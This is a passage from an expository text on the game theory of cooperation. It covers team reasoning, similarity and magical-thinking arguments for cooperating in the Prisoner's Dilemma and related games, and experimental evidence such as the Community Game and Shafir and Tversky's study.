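A description might also change the question a player asks. In standard game theory, Ann asks, "What should I do, given what Ben may do?" In team reasoning, a theory developed by the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, she asks, "What should we do?" She finds the combination of moves that is best for the pair and does her part in it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where 2R is greater than T + S, her part is to cooperate.

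Ann's own payoffs need not change. She may still rank T above R for herself, and would say so if asked. Binmore would infer from her cooperation that she prefers R to T, but she was deciding what the pair should do, so her choice doesn't reveal her personal ranking.

Bacharach thought people are likely to reason as a team when they notice an outcome that both would prefer, that neither can bring about alone, and that they might miss if each decides separately. The Prisoner's Dilemma fits this description, but it also tempts each player to exploit the other, which draws attention back to what "I" should do. Bacharach therefore expected some people to see the game as a team problem and others to see it as an individual one. A name like "Community Game" could plausibly lead more people to see it as a team problem.

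One objection is that this is altruism under another name. In the Stockholm game, anyone who gives the other's payoff more than two-thirds of the weight of her own will cooperate whatever she expects, exactly as a team reasoner would. But the two theories come apart in a game called Hi-Lo:

| Hi-Lo | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost anyone would choose High. But if Ann expects Ben to choose Low, she does better by choosing Low too, so both matching outcomes are equilibria. Altruism doesn't change this, because if she values his payoff as much as her own, the payoffs double to 4 and 2 and Low is still the better reply to Low. A team reasoner would choose High because the pair does best when both choose it.

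Choosing High doesn't prove that someone is reasoning as a team. A player who thinks Ben is equally likely to make either move will also choose High, since it yields 1 on average and Low yields 0.5. A Stag Hunt in which hare is risk-dominant is a stricter test, because a player who thinks both moves equally likely would choose hare, while a team reasoner who trusts the other to reason the same way would choose stag. In the hardest of Dal Bó and colleagues' games, hardly anyone was still choosing stag by the end.

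Bacharach could explain this, because he allowed for team reasoners who know that others may not reason as a team. In that game T, R, P and S were 85, 90, 60 and 10. If everyone else hunts hare, team reasoners should hunt stag only when they make up at least 45 percent of the players, judging by the pair's average payoff. But in the Stockholm Prisoner's Dilemma they should cooperate however rare they are, because even one cooperator raises the pair's total from 40 kronor to 85.

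The Stockholm results are evidence against the idea that the name prompted this kind of team reasoning. If "Community" had made more people ask what was best for the pair, more second movers should have responded to cooperation by cooperating. Sugden's version fits better, because his team reasoners do their part only if they expect the other player to do the same, and a name could affect that expectation. But such team reasoners are hard to distinguish from players with Stag Hunt payoffs.

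### If the other player is like me

Another argument for cooperating changes neither the payoffs nor who is deciding. Ann and Ben face the same problem, so if they think alike, they will probably reach the same answer. If Ben is certain to do whatever Ann does, she can get only R or P, and R is better. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, trace this argument to Rapoport and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

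Ann doesn't need to be certain. Suppose that, whichever move she makes, Ben makes the same one with probability p. Her expected payoffs are:

- for cooperating, pR + (1 − p)S
- for defecting, pP + (1 − p)T

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

p > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 5/7, or about 71 percent. The Stockholm payoffs happen to give the same figure.

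The psychologist Ilan Fischer built a theory of behaviour on this idea, called subjective expected relative similarity. People estimate how similar the other player is to them in strategic terms, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* uses the theory to classify games by whether such an estimate can affect the players' choices, and suggests that mediators could change the outcome of some conflicts by changing how similar the two sides think they are. With the ranks 4 to 1 as payoffs, the condition gives these results:

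| Game | Cooperate if the chance of matching moves is above |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3/4 |
| Stag Hunt | 1/2 |
| Hawk-Dove | 1/2 |
| Leader | 1/2 |
| Harmony | 1/4 |
| Hero | any chance |
| Deadlock | never |

The Harmony row is a reason to doubt the argument. If Ann thinks Ben is 80 percent likely to do the opposite of what she does, then according to the formula she should defect, even though cooperating is better for her whatever he does.

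Similarity doesn't always help either. In Leader, two drivers who are sure they think alike will both wait, although both would gain if one went first. Sasidevan and Sinha partly avoid this by assuming that similar players choose the same probability of cooperating, which lets their actual moves differ. In Leader, each should cooperate with probability 5/8, for an average payoff of about 2.56. That is slightly better than the 2.5 they get at the ordinary mixed equilibrium, but well below the 3.5 they would average by taking turns. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, each should cooperate two-thirds of the time.

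Binmore objects that the original argument considers only the two outcomes in which the players make the same choice. Sasidevan and Sinha answer, correctly, that their players can reach all four outcomes, but they still don't let Ann choose a different probability of cooperating from Ben's. If she could, she would do best to defect every time.

### Evidence about Ben, or influence over him?

The main objection to the argument from similarity is that Ann's choice doesn't affect Ben's. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and p is 0.9. By the formula, cooperating is worth 2.7 to Ann and defecting 1.4. These figures are based on Ben being 90 percent likely to cooperate if she cooperates and only 10 percent likely if she defects. But if her choice doesn't affect his, the chance that he cooperates is the same whatever she does. If that chance is 90 percent, she gets 2.7 on average by cooperating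 and 4.6 by defecting. If it is 10 percent, she gets 0.3 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting.

The disagreement is sharpest if Ben is an exact copy of Ann, deciding in identical circumstances. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what they should expect if they perform it. They tell Ann to cooperate, because her cooperation would be nearly conclusive evidence of his. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes, and tell her to defect. They accept that Ben will defect too and that both will get 1. In their view, Ann was unlucky to face a copy who was going to defect, and cooperating would only have reduced her payoff to 0.

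*A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2014) connects this dispute to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a very good predictor has already foreseen a person's choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed in 1969 that people split almost evenly over the problem, and that many on each side think the other side is just being silly.

Two strangers in an experiment are much less alike than replicas. Suppose Ann has no idea how many people cooperate and considers every possible share equally likely. Her own choice is a sample of one, and by Bayes's rule the chance that the next person does the same is two-thirds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is just short of the 5/7 needed for cooperating to match defecting in expected payoff. If she has already seen how other people play, her own choice is even weaker evidence. So for strangers, the argument often fails even when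 a player's own choice counts as evidence of what the other will do.

People may still behave as if they could influence each other. Daley and Sadowski call this magical thinking and treat it as a mistake. They cite an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people bet more on a coin that was about to be tossed than on one that had already landed out of sight.

In their model, each player believes that the opponent will copy his move with some probability α, and will otherwise choose independently. Suppose a share q of independent opponents defect. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

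α(R − P) ≥ (1 − α)[q(P − S) + (1 − q)(T − R)].

The left side is what the player thinks he gains by cooperating if the opponent's choice follows his own, and the right side is what he loses by cooperating if the opponent chooses independently. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, he needs an α of at least 1/3 to cooperate if all independent opponents defect, and at least 1/2 if they all cooperate. If α were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in a population, players with an α above about 0.44 would cooperate, which is 56 percent of them.

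The best evidence for the model comes from an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, 37 percent of people cooperated. Only about 15 percent did when they knew that the other player had already cooperated, and almost nobody did when they knew that the other had defected. People who want to repay cooperation should be most willing to cooperate when they are sure of receiving it, whereas people who think their choice can influence the other player have a reason to cooperate only while the other's move is unknown.

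The model predicts more cooperation in Hawk-Dove than the mixed equilibrium does. Daley and Sadowski cite experiments that found this, but the festival visitors in Barcelona cooperated less than the mixed equilibrium predicts.

Magical thinking could also explain part of what Ellingsen and colleagues found. If the word "Community" makes the other player seem more like oneself, it should raise cooperation when both are choosing, but not when a computer chooses or when the other player has already moved. Magical thinking can't explain all the cooperation, since about as many people cooperated with the computer as with a person in the Stock Market Game. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling players under both names that the same share of earlier players had cooperated. The difference in cooperation between the names should then disappear if they work only by changing how much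 cooperation players expect, but some of it should remain if they work by making the other player seem similar.
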